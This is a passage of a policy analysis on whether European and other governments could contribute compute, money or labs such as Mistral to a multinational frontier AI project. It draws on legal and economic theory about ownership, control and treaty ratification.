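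The plan would cost about €30 billion. The EU and national governments would supply up to €10 billion and private investors the other €20 billion, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). The EU may pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computers, or €680 million if they cost €4 billion, and one or more member states must at least match its contribution. If the EU pays the full 17 per cent and member states pay the same amount, public bodies get 34 per cent of the computing time and the private consortium can sell the other 66 per cent.

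Most of the public money is not yet available. The EU has committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Matching money from member states would raise the first billion to €2 billion, which would cover at most about 7 per cent of the cost of seven sites at €4 billion or more each. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reports that France planned to contribute €100 million.

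The public will not own any part of the gigafactories either. The law let the EU own a share of the computers or commit to buying time on them, and Open Future found that the EU chose the second option in the tender. Private consortia will therefore own the sites, and governments will be their customers. The tender also allows American cloud companies to reserve capacity and run their own services on it, and it exempts those services from some of the rules meant to keep the sites under European control.

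Bidding has been slow. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and by that summer 76 groups had expressed interest. The formal call opened on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December because nobody had bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often bid on the last day, so the lack of early bids is weak evidence that the groups had lost interest.

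The next delay came on 5 November, when EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for one of its two parts to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budgets and commit money. The other part kept its December deadline. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) had promised to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, so a joint project could not count on a gigafactory before the second half of 2028.

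### Why computing time is a different contribution from a lab

A contract for time on a gigafactory would give a joint project the use of some chips for at least five years, but no models or people who know how to train them. When the contract ended, the project would keep only what it had trained. A lab brings its weights, unpublished methods and staff, and it can usually rent computers.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta had plenty of computing power and data but seemed to struggle to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. If Europe contributed only computing time, it would depend on the other parties for the skills to use it, and they could get computing time elsewhere.

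Public compute also comes with rules about who may use it. The EU's share of a gigafactory is for users in a member state, or in a country associated with one of three EU funding programmes. Britain is associated with the research programme, Horizon Europe, but the United States and China are not. A joint project could therefore qualify if its headquarters were in Paris or London, but not if they were in San Francisco or Shanghai.

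The private owners of a gigafactory could not turn it over to a joint project on their own either. Each site will have a public body made up of the Commission and the states that helped pay for the site. This body must approve any change of ultimate ownership or control that affects public interests, any move of critical equipment out of the EU, and any access agreement with a foreign organisation that raises security concerns. Like the American golden share in US Steel, these powers let governments block a transfer without giving them ownership.

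Computing time has one great advantage as a contribution, which is that a public body that has paid for it can give it away without buying out shareholders or persuading founders. The law allows this on a small scale, since the EU may give free time to European projects that build open frontier models and win a competition for it.

### Mistral, ASML and Google DeepMind

Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, is the closest the EU has to a frontier lab, although its models trail the best American ones. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. That valuation was about a quarter of DeepSeek's a month later.

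The South Korean company Samsung led Mistral's €3bn funding round. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission backs, co-led it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). So the EU has some public money in Mistral, but the Swedish investment firm EQT, not the Commission, runs the fund (Kitson, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a valuation of €21bn*).

The investors in this round together bought at most about 14 per cent of Mistral, or €3 billion out of €21 billion. ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, had bought about 11 per cent a year earlier for €1.3 billion. If it bought nothing in the new round, it now has between 9 and 10 per cent. Other shareholders include the three founders, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, and American venture firms. Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, asks how far a company with so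 many American, Asian and Gulf investors is still French. Its headquarters and founders are French, which matters more for a treaty than the nationality of its shareholders, because France makes the law that governs the company.

ASML is important to a joint project because it is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC needs them to make Nvidia's best products. But ASML has no AI chips to contribute. Its machines go to chip factories, and new factories take years to build, so donating machines would not help the project train its first models.

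The Netherlands can offer a say over who gets ASML's chipmaking machines. The Dutch government licenses the company's exports and has never let it ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Washington shares this power because the machines contain American parts, including a light source that ASML makes in San Diego. The Dutch could therefore help enforce a rule that only the joint project gets the newest chips, as Belfield's plan would require, but they probably could not relax the controls if the United States objected.

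Google DeepMind is the strongest lab with its headquarters in Europe, but it is in London and belongs to Alphabet, whose founders would have to consent to any transfer. The British government can only block a transfer, using the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which covers deals involving intellectual property as well as shares. In July 2022, ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could also use it to keep DeepMind's British-held technology from going to a project they distrusted.

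### What the EU has the power to sign

The EU can act only where its treaties give it powers, and those powers vary by subject. In research, it can run programmes and make agreements with other countries, while member states stay free to do the same. The EU set up EuroHPC JU under this power. National governments meeting in the Council adopt the rules of such a body by qualified majority, so no single government can block them, and the European Parliament gives only an opinion. The gigafactory law took just six months to pass.

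Only the EU can set its members' trade policy, so France could not sign a treaty that changed tariffs on AI chips. The EU also writes the common rules on sensitive exports, but national authorities grant the licences, which is why ASML applies to the Dutch government. The EU has less power over industrial policy, because its own treaties let it support and coordinate national policies but not require governments to change their laws.

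Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". A lab whose models can break into computer systems would be at least partly a national security matter, and governments could use the clause to keep EU institutions out of decisions about it. But the EU's Court of Justice has held that a government does not escape EU law just by invoking national security.

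Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union leaves the system of property ownership to each member state, so the EU cannot decide whether Mistral is state-owned or private. France could decide to nationalise the company, but EU rules on competition and subsidies would still apply to it.

National governments also decide whether foreigners may buy sensitive companies. EU rules adopted in 2019 let the Commission and other member states comment on a purchase, but the country where the company is based makes the final decision. In December 2025, negotiators agreed on a stricter version that requires every member state to screen purchases in fields including AI but still leaves the final decision to the company's home country.

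A treaty for a joint lab would probably touch on several of these subjects. When an agreement goes beyond the EU's own powers, the EU and its member states usually sign it as a "mixed" agreement, which each member state must then ratify under its own constitution. This can take years. The Belgian region of Wallonia held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada for days in October 2016. Most of that agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, but about ten member states had still not ratified it by 2025.

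Mixed agreements are not always necessary. Where the EU and its member states share a power, as they do in research, the Council can choose to let the EU sign alone. A treaty limited to shared research and computing time might therefore need only the EU's signature, while one that also covered security, ownership and military uses might need those of all 27 member states as well.

### How three European pledges would work

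Europe could fairly easily promise the joint project a tenth of JUPITER's computing time, equal to the full-time use of about 2,400 chips, because the EU controls half of the machine's time and would need only a fifth of its own share. EuroHPC JU's governing board, on which the Commission and the participating states vote, would set the conditions of access, and the German research centre would schedule the work. The EU would need Germany's consent to offer more than its half.

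Getting time on a gigafactory would take longer, even once one existed. If American or Chinese organisations wanted to use one, EuroHPC JU could negotiate a cooperation agreement with their governments. The public body at the site might then have to approve their access. Officials and ministers would make these decisions, and national parliaments would not have to ratify them.

A pledge of money would be harder. Suppose the EU promised €1 billion a year for seven years, which is as much each year as it has so far committed to the gigafactories in total. The Commission would first need to propose a programme, or a new joint body like EuroHPC JU, to spend the money. The spending would also have to fit within the EU's long-term budget, which all 27 governments must agree on and the European Parliament must approve. So even if a majority of governments created the project's European arm, a single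 government could leave it without money by holding out in the budget talks. After the long-term budget was agreed, the Council and Parliament would still have to approve each year's spending.

Any member state could promise its own money sooner if its parliament agreed, but the gigafactory call suggests that even this is not certain. States with unfinished budgets could make provisional promises but had to confirm them six weeks before bids closed, according to EuroHPC JU, and several needed more time.

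For Mistral, the EU's signature would be almost worthless, because France would have to do the work:

1. The French government would ask Mistral's founders and main investors to sell or merge. It could offer contracts and subsidies, and Bpifrance could vote its small stake in favour.
2. If they agreed, the economy ministry would review the sale to a foreign or international body. It could approve the sale, block it or set conditions, such as keeping the research in Paris.
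3. The European Commission might have to clear the merger under competition law, and any French money in the deal under the rules on subsidies.
4. If the owners refused, the government could ask parliament to nationalise the company and would have to pay fair compensation in advance.
5. Either way, Mistral's researchers could resign.

France has taken the fourth step before, nationalising five industrial groups and 39 banks in 1982. The Constitutional Council accepted the principle but rejected the first compensation terms, and parliament had to rewrite the law. Buying Mistral would cost more than €21 billion, under 1 per cent of France's yearly output, so money would be less of an obstacle for France than for Washington.

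It is less clear what the €21 billion would buy. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so the joint project could download those for free. It would be paying for the unpublished models, the data centres and above all the staff, who might leave if Mistral were nationalised. Much like the United States and China, France can therefore be confident of blocking a sale but not of delivering a working lab.

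### ITER, CERN, Galileo and the European Space Agency

European governments have pooled expensive technology many times, and they have not always used the EU to do it.

| Project | Who signs for Europe | Who pays | Who votes | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER (fusion reactor) | Euratom, one of seven members | Europe about 45% of construction, the other six about 9% each | Unanimity on some major decisions; otherwise weighted votes if consensus fails | Start planned for 2016, now 2034 |
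| CERN (particle physics) | 25 member states | States, according to national income | One vote per state | Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, about three years late |
| Galileo (satellite navigation) | The EU, which owns the system | Mainly the EU budget | EU institutions, under EU law | First services planned for 2008, arrived in 2016 |
| European Space Agency (ESA) | 23 member states | National income for core work, chosen amounts for the rest | One vote per state; only participants vote on optional programmes | Ariane 6 rocket flew in 2024, four years late |

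ITER is the best precedent for a single European signature. Its other members are the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, so it also shows that rivals can build something together. Europe joined through Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which has the same member states as the EU but its own treaty. That treaty let Euratom conclude the ITER agreement with the approval of national governments in the Council, without 25 separate ratifications. No equivalent treaty exists for AI. Europe also took on five times the cost share of any other member in return for its influence and for having the reactor built in France.

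ITER's members contribute mainly finished parts and each keeps its own fusion research, so the project did not have to absorb anyone's leading laboratory. Fusion also has no commercial product yet, whereas a member of an AI project would be sharing something its companies already sell.

Galileo shows how the gigafactories' financing could fail. A private consortium was originally supposed to pay about two thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites, the same share that private investors are supposed to pay for the gigafactories. Talks collapsed in 2007, largely because the companies did not want to bear the commercial risk, and the EU took over the whole cost. The gigafactories may still find investors, because demand for AI computing is much better established than demand was for a second satellite navigation system when the American one was free. If they do not, governments will have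 to pay more or build less.

China became a partner in Galileo under an agreement signed in 2003 and was to contribute €200 million. The Europeans wanted its money and its market but would not give it access to the system's secure signal or a real share in decisions, so China built its own system, BeiDou. A partner that pays into an AI project but has no say in it might also use what it has learned to build its own.

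Countries that join a project through the EU, rather than as individual members, can lose their place if they leave the EU. When Britain left, it lost its place in ITER and its access to Galileo's secure service, although British companies had helped to build the satellites. It stayed in CERN and ESA because it was a member of both in its own right. ESA also awards each country's industry contracts roughly in proportion to what the country pays, which keeps governments willing to contribute but can mean that the best supplier does not get the work.

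All four projects ran late, by three to eighteen years. Delays that long would ruin an AI project, because models are out of date within months. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fusion reactor or a particle collider has to be invented as well as built, while anyone with money and electricity can buy an AI cluster. xAI set up its first large cluster in about four months in 2024. The gigafactory call is a fairer comparison, and nearly two years after the announcement the EU had not chosen any sites.

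### Who should hold Europe's seat

The case for having the EU sign is that it already has the computing time, a budget and a body that can sign contracts with foreign governments. This would also give small member states a voice and stop the other parties from playing European governments off against each other. But the EU has no authority over the labs and companies that the others would want most. It could not promise Mistral's staff or ASML's export licences, and every member state would probably have to ratify a treaty broad enough to include them.

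A few leading states could deliver more of these things. France makes the laws that apply to Mistral, the Netherlands licenses ASML and Germany controls half of JUPITER. Airbus began in a similar way in 1970, when French and German companies formed a partnership with money from their governments. Its first aircraft was flying within two years, a far better record than the four projects above. But Airbus built on aircraft makers that each country already had, whereas most of these states have no leading AI lab. The group would also lack the EU's money and computing time, and the governments left out would vote on whether to release either. EU law offers a compromise called enhanced cooperation, which lets a group of nine or more member states use EU institutions to go ahead without the rest.

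Abecassis and colleagues argue for a wider coalition. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published their blueprint, whose 29 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It addresses "bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing power that cannot keep up with the frontier alone. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea could join EU members in such a group.

The blueprint's argument starts from the cost of training. Serving twice as many users takes about twice as much computing power, but a model costs the same to train however many people use it. Countries that train one model together can therefore share the largest expense. The alternatives are to buy American or Chinese models, which their owners can cut off, to rely on open models that may stop appearing, or to back national companies that are behind the frontier and may need foreign owners. The first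 risk became real seven months after the blueprint appeared, when the Fable 5 order cut off Anthropic's European customers.

The blueprint recommends setting up a few core research sites, fewer than there are member countries, and sharing costs and licences according to what each member contributes. Governments would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to its managers. Abecassis and colleagues do not propose particular shares or votes, or say which governments should sign first. Even if the project never reaches the frontier, they expect useful results such as better datasets and the return of researchers from abroad.

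Their evidence that the coalition could reach the frontier is weaker. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But citations measure past academic influence better than the ability to train a frontier model today, and the count includes people who left Europe years ago and now work for American labs. Some of them would return for an inspiring project, though it is hard to guess how many would give up shares in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

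The computing figures are discouraging too. The blueprint counted on five gigafactories by 2027, but there will be none. The blueprint projects that a leading cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, several times the €4 billion to €5 billion that Open Future gives as the minimum for a gigafactory. Belfield expects that by 2030 a frontier training run could use tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. All seven gigafactories together would have about 600,000 newer and faster chips. The chips would also be spread across at least seven countries, because governments want sites at home, although the blueprint says concentrated computing power works better. Clever research might make up for some of this, as Abecassis and colleagues say it did at DeepSeek, but the leading labs can copy a published method and run it on more chips.

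Britain already takes part in EuroHPC JU, and adding it would help with talent because London has many researchers whom DeepMind trained or attracted, but it would not bring in DeepMind itself. The strongest objection to the plan is that even a wider coalition would still depend on American chips, which Washington could restrict if it disliked the project.

The coalition would still have an advantage over a merger like OpenSeek because its members would be building a new lab, so nobody would have to buy out Mistral's investors or win over Alphabet's founders. The member governments would own the lab from the start and, if it succeeded, could decide on their own to bring it into a larger pool. Neither the American nor the Chinese government can do that with any of its country's leading labs.

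## Why equal terms give unequal results

A treaty that gives every government the same duties could still cost one country's investors hundreds of billions of dollars and another's nothing. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Lab A is worth $800 billion and belongs mostly to private investors. Its government holds 5 per cent of the shares and must respect the other owners' rights. Lab B is worth $60 billion. Its government holds only 3 per cent but can usually get the lab to do what it wants. Party C has no lab and offers computing time worth $20 billion. A is worth about 13 times as much as B, which is close to the real ratio between OpenAI's target price and DeepSeek's valuation in October 2026.

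### What each side would bring

If A and B merged by value, A's owners would get 93 per cent of the new company and B's owners 7 per cent. Nobody would lose money, but B's government might refuse to sign for such a small share. If they split the company 50-50, each side would get $430 billion of the $860 billion total. A's owners would lose $370 billion and B's owners would gain the same amount, more than six times what B was worth. As a shareholder, B's government would be entitled to only about $11 billion of that gain. The rest would go to B's founders and private investors.

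With C included, three equal shares of the $880 billion total would be about $293 billion each. A's owners would lose $507 billion. C would gain $273 billion, more than B would, in return for computing time that the project could have rented.

The merged lab might be worth more than its parts. A's owners would break even on a 50-50 split if the merged lab were worth $1,600 billion, $740 billion more than A and B are worth separately. Goldstein and Salib argue that a joint lab would make war less likely, and the lower risk of war alone could be worth more than $740 billion. But everyone in both countries would share that benefit, and A's shareholders could not charge them for it.

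A merger by value would also need a price that both sides accepted. Anthropic sold shares at $83 when it listed. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, and the closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's value fell by roughly $260 billion between the opening and the close, nearly three times the value of DeepSeek.

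A's government owns shares worth $40 billion that it could contribute to the pool, and B's government owns shares worth $1.8 billion. But B's government may have enough influence to contribute the whole of B's lab, worth $60 billion. It would then contribute more than A's government, even though B's lab is much weaker.

Milhaupt and Zheng (2014), in *Beyond Ownership*, argue that the Chinese state has more control over private companies than one would expect from its shares, and less over state-owned ones. They describe how the agency that oversees state-owned companies planned to put about two dozen of the smaller ones into a new holding company. The companies resisted fiercely, and a year after the holding company opened, it had acquired only one. Since the state had such difficulty combining companies it owned, B's government might also struggle to bring a lab it merely influences into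 the pool.

### Who decides what the treaty leaves out

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory that helps explain why the same clause can have different effects. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. No contract can cover every event, so somebody has to decide the cases it leaves out. In their theory, owning an asset means having the right to make those decisions.

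*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term contract for coal that does not mention ash. Ten years later the plant needs coal with little ash, which costs the mine more to produce. The mine can demand a high price for switching, because the plant has no other supplier nearby. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, it could have ordered the cleaner coal.

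A treaty on a joint lab would have gaps like this too. Suppose it entitles both governments to every finished model, but a half-trained model turns out to be extremely good at finding flaws in military software. The treaty does not specify whether the lab should finish the model, delete it or share it as it is. Whoever makes that decision has more power than the shares and votes set out in the treaty suggest.

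Hart points out that buying the mine would not help much if nobody could replace its manager, because the manager could still demand a huge pay rise for producing the cleaner coal. Leading AI researchers may be similarly hard to replace. A joint project that owned A's weights and computers might still have to bargain with the few people who know how to train the next model.

Economists disagree about parts of the theory. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) argues that models with complete contracts may also be able to explain ownership and authority. The more relevant criticism here, from *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership*, is that the theory implicitly assumes owners can perfectly enforce their residual rights. B's founder, for example, may have the legal right to decide every unforeseen case but still yield to pressure from an official.

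### Two board seats with one vote each

Suppose the joint lab's board has one director from each parent. A's director is a venture capitalist who invested in it, and B's is its founder. Each has one vote, and they must decide what to do with the half-trained model.

The investor's interests are fairly easy to predict. Hart cites research by Kaplan and Strömberg on American-style venture-capital contracts, which often give investors more control when a company does badly and return it to the founder when the company does well. A's government can lobby the investor or threaten new rules, but it cannot count on the investor's vote. If the investor thinks deleting the model would lower the value of the shares, the government may fail to persuade it.

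B's founder has no such contract with the government, so outsiders cannot read what he has agreed to. Milhaupt and Zheng describe how Chinese regulators call managers in for "interviews". In 2010, the planning agency interviewed the main cooking-oil producers three times to hold down food prices, and in one interview told them to freeze their prices for four months. The producers complied, although cooking oil was not among the few products whose prices the agency could legally set. If B's government worked the same way, it could decide the founder's vote in a meeting, and the board would have one investor and, in effect, one government.

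Founders may also influence the government. Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private companies were or had been members of party or state bodies, such as local people's congresses. These bodies have little power, but membership helps business people build useful connections. A founder with such connections might persuade officials that his plan for the model is best for the country. However, the evidence is more than ten years old, and officials have since been both harsher and friendlier towards technology companies.

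### Four clauses

Suppose A is subject to American law, B is subject to Chinese law, and C is a group of European governments. All three sign a treaty with the same four clauses.

| Clause | Main loss on A's side | Main loss on B's side | Main loss on C's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer all shares in your lab | Private investors' $760 billion of shares | Private investors' $58.2 billion of shares | None |
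| Give the joint board the final say | Founders' and investors' control | The founder's legal control | Some control over its computers |
| Bar frontier training outside the project | Competing labs' main business | Competing labs' main business | The chance to build its own lab |
| Allow withdrawal with return of assets | Secrets that B's staff have learned | Few secrets that A lacked | Computing time already used |

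#### Transfer all shares

A's government would have to obtain the 95 per cent that it does not own. The president probably could not order a seizure. President Truman tried this with steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled it unlawful, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts. Congress could pass a law, but the Constitution would still require compensation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that even taking half of a lab's shares without payment would be unconstitutional, and that calling it a tax would not change that. It also says that pressuring a company into giving up shares is less clearly unconstitutional. A's government might therefore offer subsidies or threaten new rules, but gaining the subsidies or avoiding the rules would have to be worth more than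 760 billion dollars to investors, because they rarely sell a whole company for less than its market price.

B's private investors would lose their shares too. They may have a formal right to compensation, but they would find it harder to get a court to stop the transfer. Foreign shareholders might do better than local ones, since many investment treaties let them take a government to arbitration. C has no shares to transfer, so it would meet the clause without doing anything.

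After the transfer, A's investors would have money but no votes. B's government would have given up its 3 per cent stake but kept nearly all its influence, which never came from the shares. It could still decide whether engineers travelled and whether their former employer's other businesses got licences. A's government would keep some power too. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* notes that a president could use emergency economic powers to stop money, equipment and model weights from going abroad. But A's government would mostly be able to block the project's work, while B's might also be able to direct its own people inside the project.

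#### Give the joint board the final say

Under this clause the owners keep their shares, but the board has the right to decide what the labs do. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls this right formal authority and distinguishes it from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. The board might have little real authority. A board that knows little about a proposal will often approve it, because its own choice might be worse.

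Suppose the board understands 20 of every 100 technical decisions well enough to decide for itself. The staff understand 90 per cent of the other 80, or 72 decisions, and the board accepts their advice on those. Nobody understands the last eight, so nothing is done about them. The board has formal authority over all 100 decisions but real authority over only 20. If B's former staff handle half of the 72, and their government can tell them what to recommend, that government can influence 36 decisions that the board never properly examines.

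This works only while the board and the staff want roughly the same things. If A's directors suspected that B's staff were following instructions from their own government, they might reject every proposal they did not understand, which would slow or stop the project. Aghion and Tirole also find that superiors intervene less effectively when several share authority and must agree unanimously. A board backed by three governments could therefore leave more power to the staff than a single owner would.

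Belfield describes a technical way to give directors a real veto over the start of a training run. The project's chips would begin the run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. But this would not help the directors understand what they were approving, or give them a veto over the many smaller decisions made during a run.

A's shareholders could sue its directors for voluntarily giving up control for too little in return. If a law forced the directors to give up control, the shareholders could claim that the law effectively took their property. American courts usually judge such claims by how much value the owners lost, what they could reasonably have expected when they invested, and how closely the rule resembles an outright seizure. The outcome would be hard to predict. B's founder would have little chance of winning a similar case, but he would also lose less,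 since he already had to listen to officials. C would give up some control over its computers and gain a say over two labs, which makes this the best clause for C.

#### Bar frontier training outside the project

This clause would do the most harm to companies that never joined. Suppose A has four domestic competitors. All four would have to stop training their best models without receiving shares in the joint lab. They would have a stronger reason to sue than A, whose owners would at least hold a valuable stake in a project with no competition.

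Their chances would depend on what the ban left them. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that a rule which removes all of a property's economic value can automatically count as a taking. A lab under the ban could still sell access to its existing models and train smaller ones, so a court would probably use the less predictable test described above. The government could also argue that it was responding to an emergency, which sometimes allows it to take property without paying.

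B's government could order its other labs to stop and would be unlikely to face a court case. Those labs might comply sooner, but the government could also quietly let a favourite continue. In A's country, lawsuits would delay the ban, but A's partners could read the court papers and learn who was still training, which would make A's government easier to trust in this respect.

C has no frontier lab, so it would lose nothing on the first day, but it would lose the option of building one. That option may matter a great deal to governments that joined to avoid depending on foreign models. Investors in a smaller European company might also sell their shares if it could never compete at the frontier.

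#### Allow withdrawal with return of assets

If A's side leaves after three years, it can take back its chips and any remaining money. C can take back only its unused computing time. The parties would also have to agree in the treaty who gets A's shares. If A's government had paid the investors $760 billion for them, it would now own them, so a clause meant to restore the original position would leave A nationalised.

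Knowledge would be the hardest thing to return. B could delete its copy of A's model but would keep what its engineers had learned, as Meta did after the Manus deal. If they later built a better model, nobody could say how much of the improvement came from that knowledge. A's engineers would learn from B too, but the weaker lab would usually have more to gain.

A's legal protection would be easy to lose. Musser explains that American companies protect model weights mainly as trade secrets, because copyright and patents fit them badly. A trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public. Sharing the weights inside a confidential project need not end that protection, but a leak would, and A's former owners could not restore it by winning in court. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation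 if it promises to keep them secret and then uses them to help competitors. A's former owners might therefore have a better claim against their own government than against B.

The treaty could prepare for such disputes. In *Monsanto* the Court accepted a system that required companies to arbitrate the value of their secrets before they could sue. Arbitrators could put a price on what A had shared before the project began. A's side would receive that sum if it left, but B's engineers would still know what they had learned from A.

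The country that hosted the computers would also have an advantage. If they were in the United States, the president could use the emergency powers that Redwood Research describes to stop B from taking weights home. B's government could respond by refusing to return people or equipment in its territory. Both would have the same right to withdraw, but each would control the assets in its territory.

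### Whether identical owners would pool their labs

The argument so far may exaggerate the importance of ownership. If both governments owned their labs completely, they would have no investors to pay or founders to persuade. But A would still be worth 13 times as much as B, so an equal split would still cost A's side $370 billion. A's government would also still have the reasons Belfield gives for keeping B out, which are rivalry and espionage.

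The Manhattan Project supports this view. When Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the project, no private shareholders stood in the way. Belfield notes that the United States nevertheless excluded them from decisions and denied them access to the atomic bomb afterwards. Public ownership did not produce equal terms even among wartime allies, who had no rivalry like the one between the United States and China.

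Private ownership would still limit what a willing government could do. If A's government owned the whole lab, it could accept a loss of $370 billion to avoid a war, much as governments pay for an army. A private investor in A would benefit no more from avoiding the war than a neighbour who owned no shares, and so would have no reason to pay more than the neighbour. The government would have to compensate the investors or overrule them, which would require a budget, a law and perhaps several years in court.

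Differences in control can also make rivalry worse. If A's government expects B's government to secretly direct the staff and founder, it has a reason to demand more than half of the votes. B's government may take that demand as evidence that A wants to dominate the project. If both sides had similar owners, the governments would still distrust each other, but neither would need extra votes to offset the other's hidden influence.

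On present evidence, rivalry is the more important obstacle between the United States and China. Neither government has asked its labs to merge, so no shareholder has had the chance to refuse. Ownership is probably a separate obstacle that would appear later. "Unequal control" describes that obstacle better than "unequal ownership", because A's government can learn very little from B's 3 per cent shareholding about what B's government can do.

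A project among allies would be the best test of this objection. The United States, Britain and Japan could agree on security, votes and access to the models, and then ask an American lab to join. If the lab's owners blocked the plan or demanded more money than the governments would pay, ownership would be an obstacle in its own right. If the owners agreed on acceptable terms but the governments then disagreed about secrets or control, the objection would be right, and changing who owned the labs would do little to make pooling possible.

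## Bargaining when a government needs its labs' consent

A president who promised an American lab to a joint project would have to negotiate both with foreign governments and with the people at home who could stop him. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game. He distinguishes a government that chooses to break its word from one that cannot keep it, and a partner in a pooled lab would need to know which it was dealing with.

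### Putnam's two-level model

At Level I, negotiators from two countries agree on a text. At Level II, people in each country decide whether to ratify it. They can only accept or reject it, because both countries must ratify the same text and any amendment would reopen the talks.

A negotiator's win-set is all the international deals that would get the consent needed at home. A deal can last only if it lies in both countries' win-sets, and large win-sets are more likely to overlap than small ones. The size of a win-set depends partly on what groups at home would lose if the talks failed. A lab that leads the field would lose little, so it could reject terms that a struggling lab would accept.

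Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to extra spending and tax cuts worth 1 per cent of its output, Japan agreed to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Jimmy Carter agreed to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped that minority win. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant about a policy he privately favoured. A pooling treaty might find similar allies among lab researchers who dislike the race but cannot stop it themselves.

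Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks an agreement because it would rather not comply, from involuntary defection, in which the government means to comply but domestic actors block the agreement. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports that raised tariffs on some goods, but Congress refused to ratify the change.

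Negotiators can enlarge a win-set with side payments. Carter's White House offered wavering senators favors such as public works projects to win their votes for the Panama Canal Treaty. Putnam argues that such a payment should go to people whose decision it might change. At Anthropic, paying ordinary shareholders more would do little to secure a deal, because the founders and the trustees could still refuse. Strict safety rules for the joint project might win over more of those who could block it.

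A small win-set can also help a negotiator. Putnam takes this point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that negotiators gain power when the other side can see that they cannot concede more. Carter's secretary of state, for example, repeatedly warned Panama that the canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But if the win-set is too small, there may be no deal that both sides can accept.

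### Labs as ratifiers

Ratification, in Putnam's sense, is any decision at home needed to endorse an agreement or carry it out, whether or not it involves a vote. If a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, even if parliament approved the programme. Heldt and Mello's *Two-Level Games in Foreign Policy Analysis* also includes informal kinds of ratification, such as public approval ratings.

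Labs could block a pooling treaty in much the same way as the unions. A lab's directors could refuse to sell, its shareholders could sue and its researchers could resign. The Pentagon found it hard to overrule Anthropic when the lab refused to drop two clauses from a contract.

But a lab, unlike a parliament ratifying a treaty, has to keep cooperating after it has agreed. It could hand over its current model on time and then assign its best researchers to something else. A lab can also lobby senators before they vote on the treaty, so the government may have to win over the labs before it can win over the Senate.

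The term "ratifier" is more useful if it covers only those whose refusal would stop the government from carrying out the treaty. A cloud company that owns a lab's chips would qualify, but a commentator who opposed the treaty would not. If the term covered anyone with influence, the model could explain any failed treaty afterwards but would not help predict failures.

### An example on a scale of 0 to 100

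Suppose a treaty can transfer between 0 and 100 points of control over the leading American labs to a joint project. At 0 the labs remain independent, and at 100 the project decides everything they do. The president would accept up to 80, the Senate up to 50 and the labs up to 40. Beijing needs at least 60, because it thinks a weaker project would leave the American labs free to race ahead.

Two thirds of senators must approve a treaty, so the Senate's limit is that of the 67th most willing senator. The United States can deliver only what the president, the Senate and the labs all accept, which is anything up to 40. Beijing's minimum is 60, so no deal is possible, even though the president would sign at 70.

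Money alone would not solve this. If Washington offered shareholders enough to get the labs to accept 65, the Senate would still reject anything above 50. Senators might care more about security, and want American guards at the data centres and a right to leave if China cheated. Suppose these safeguards persuade the Senate to accept 65 too.

| | At the start | With compensation only | With compensation and safeguards |
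|---|---|---|---|
| President's limit | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Senate's limit | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Labs' limit | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| Most the United States can deliver | 40 | 50 | 65 |
| Beijing's minimum | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Possible deals | None | None | 60 to 65 |

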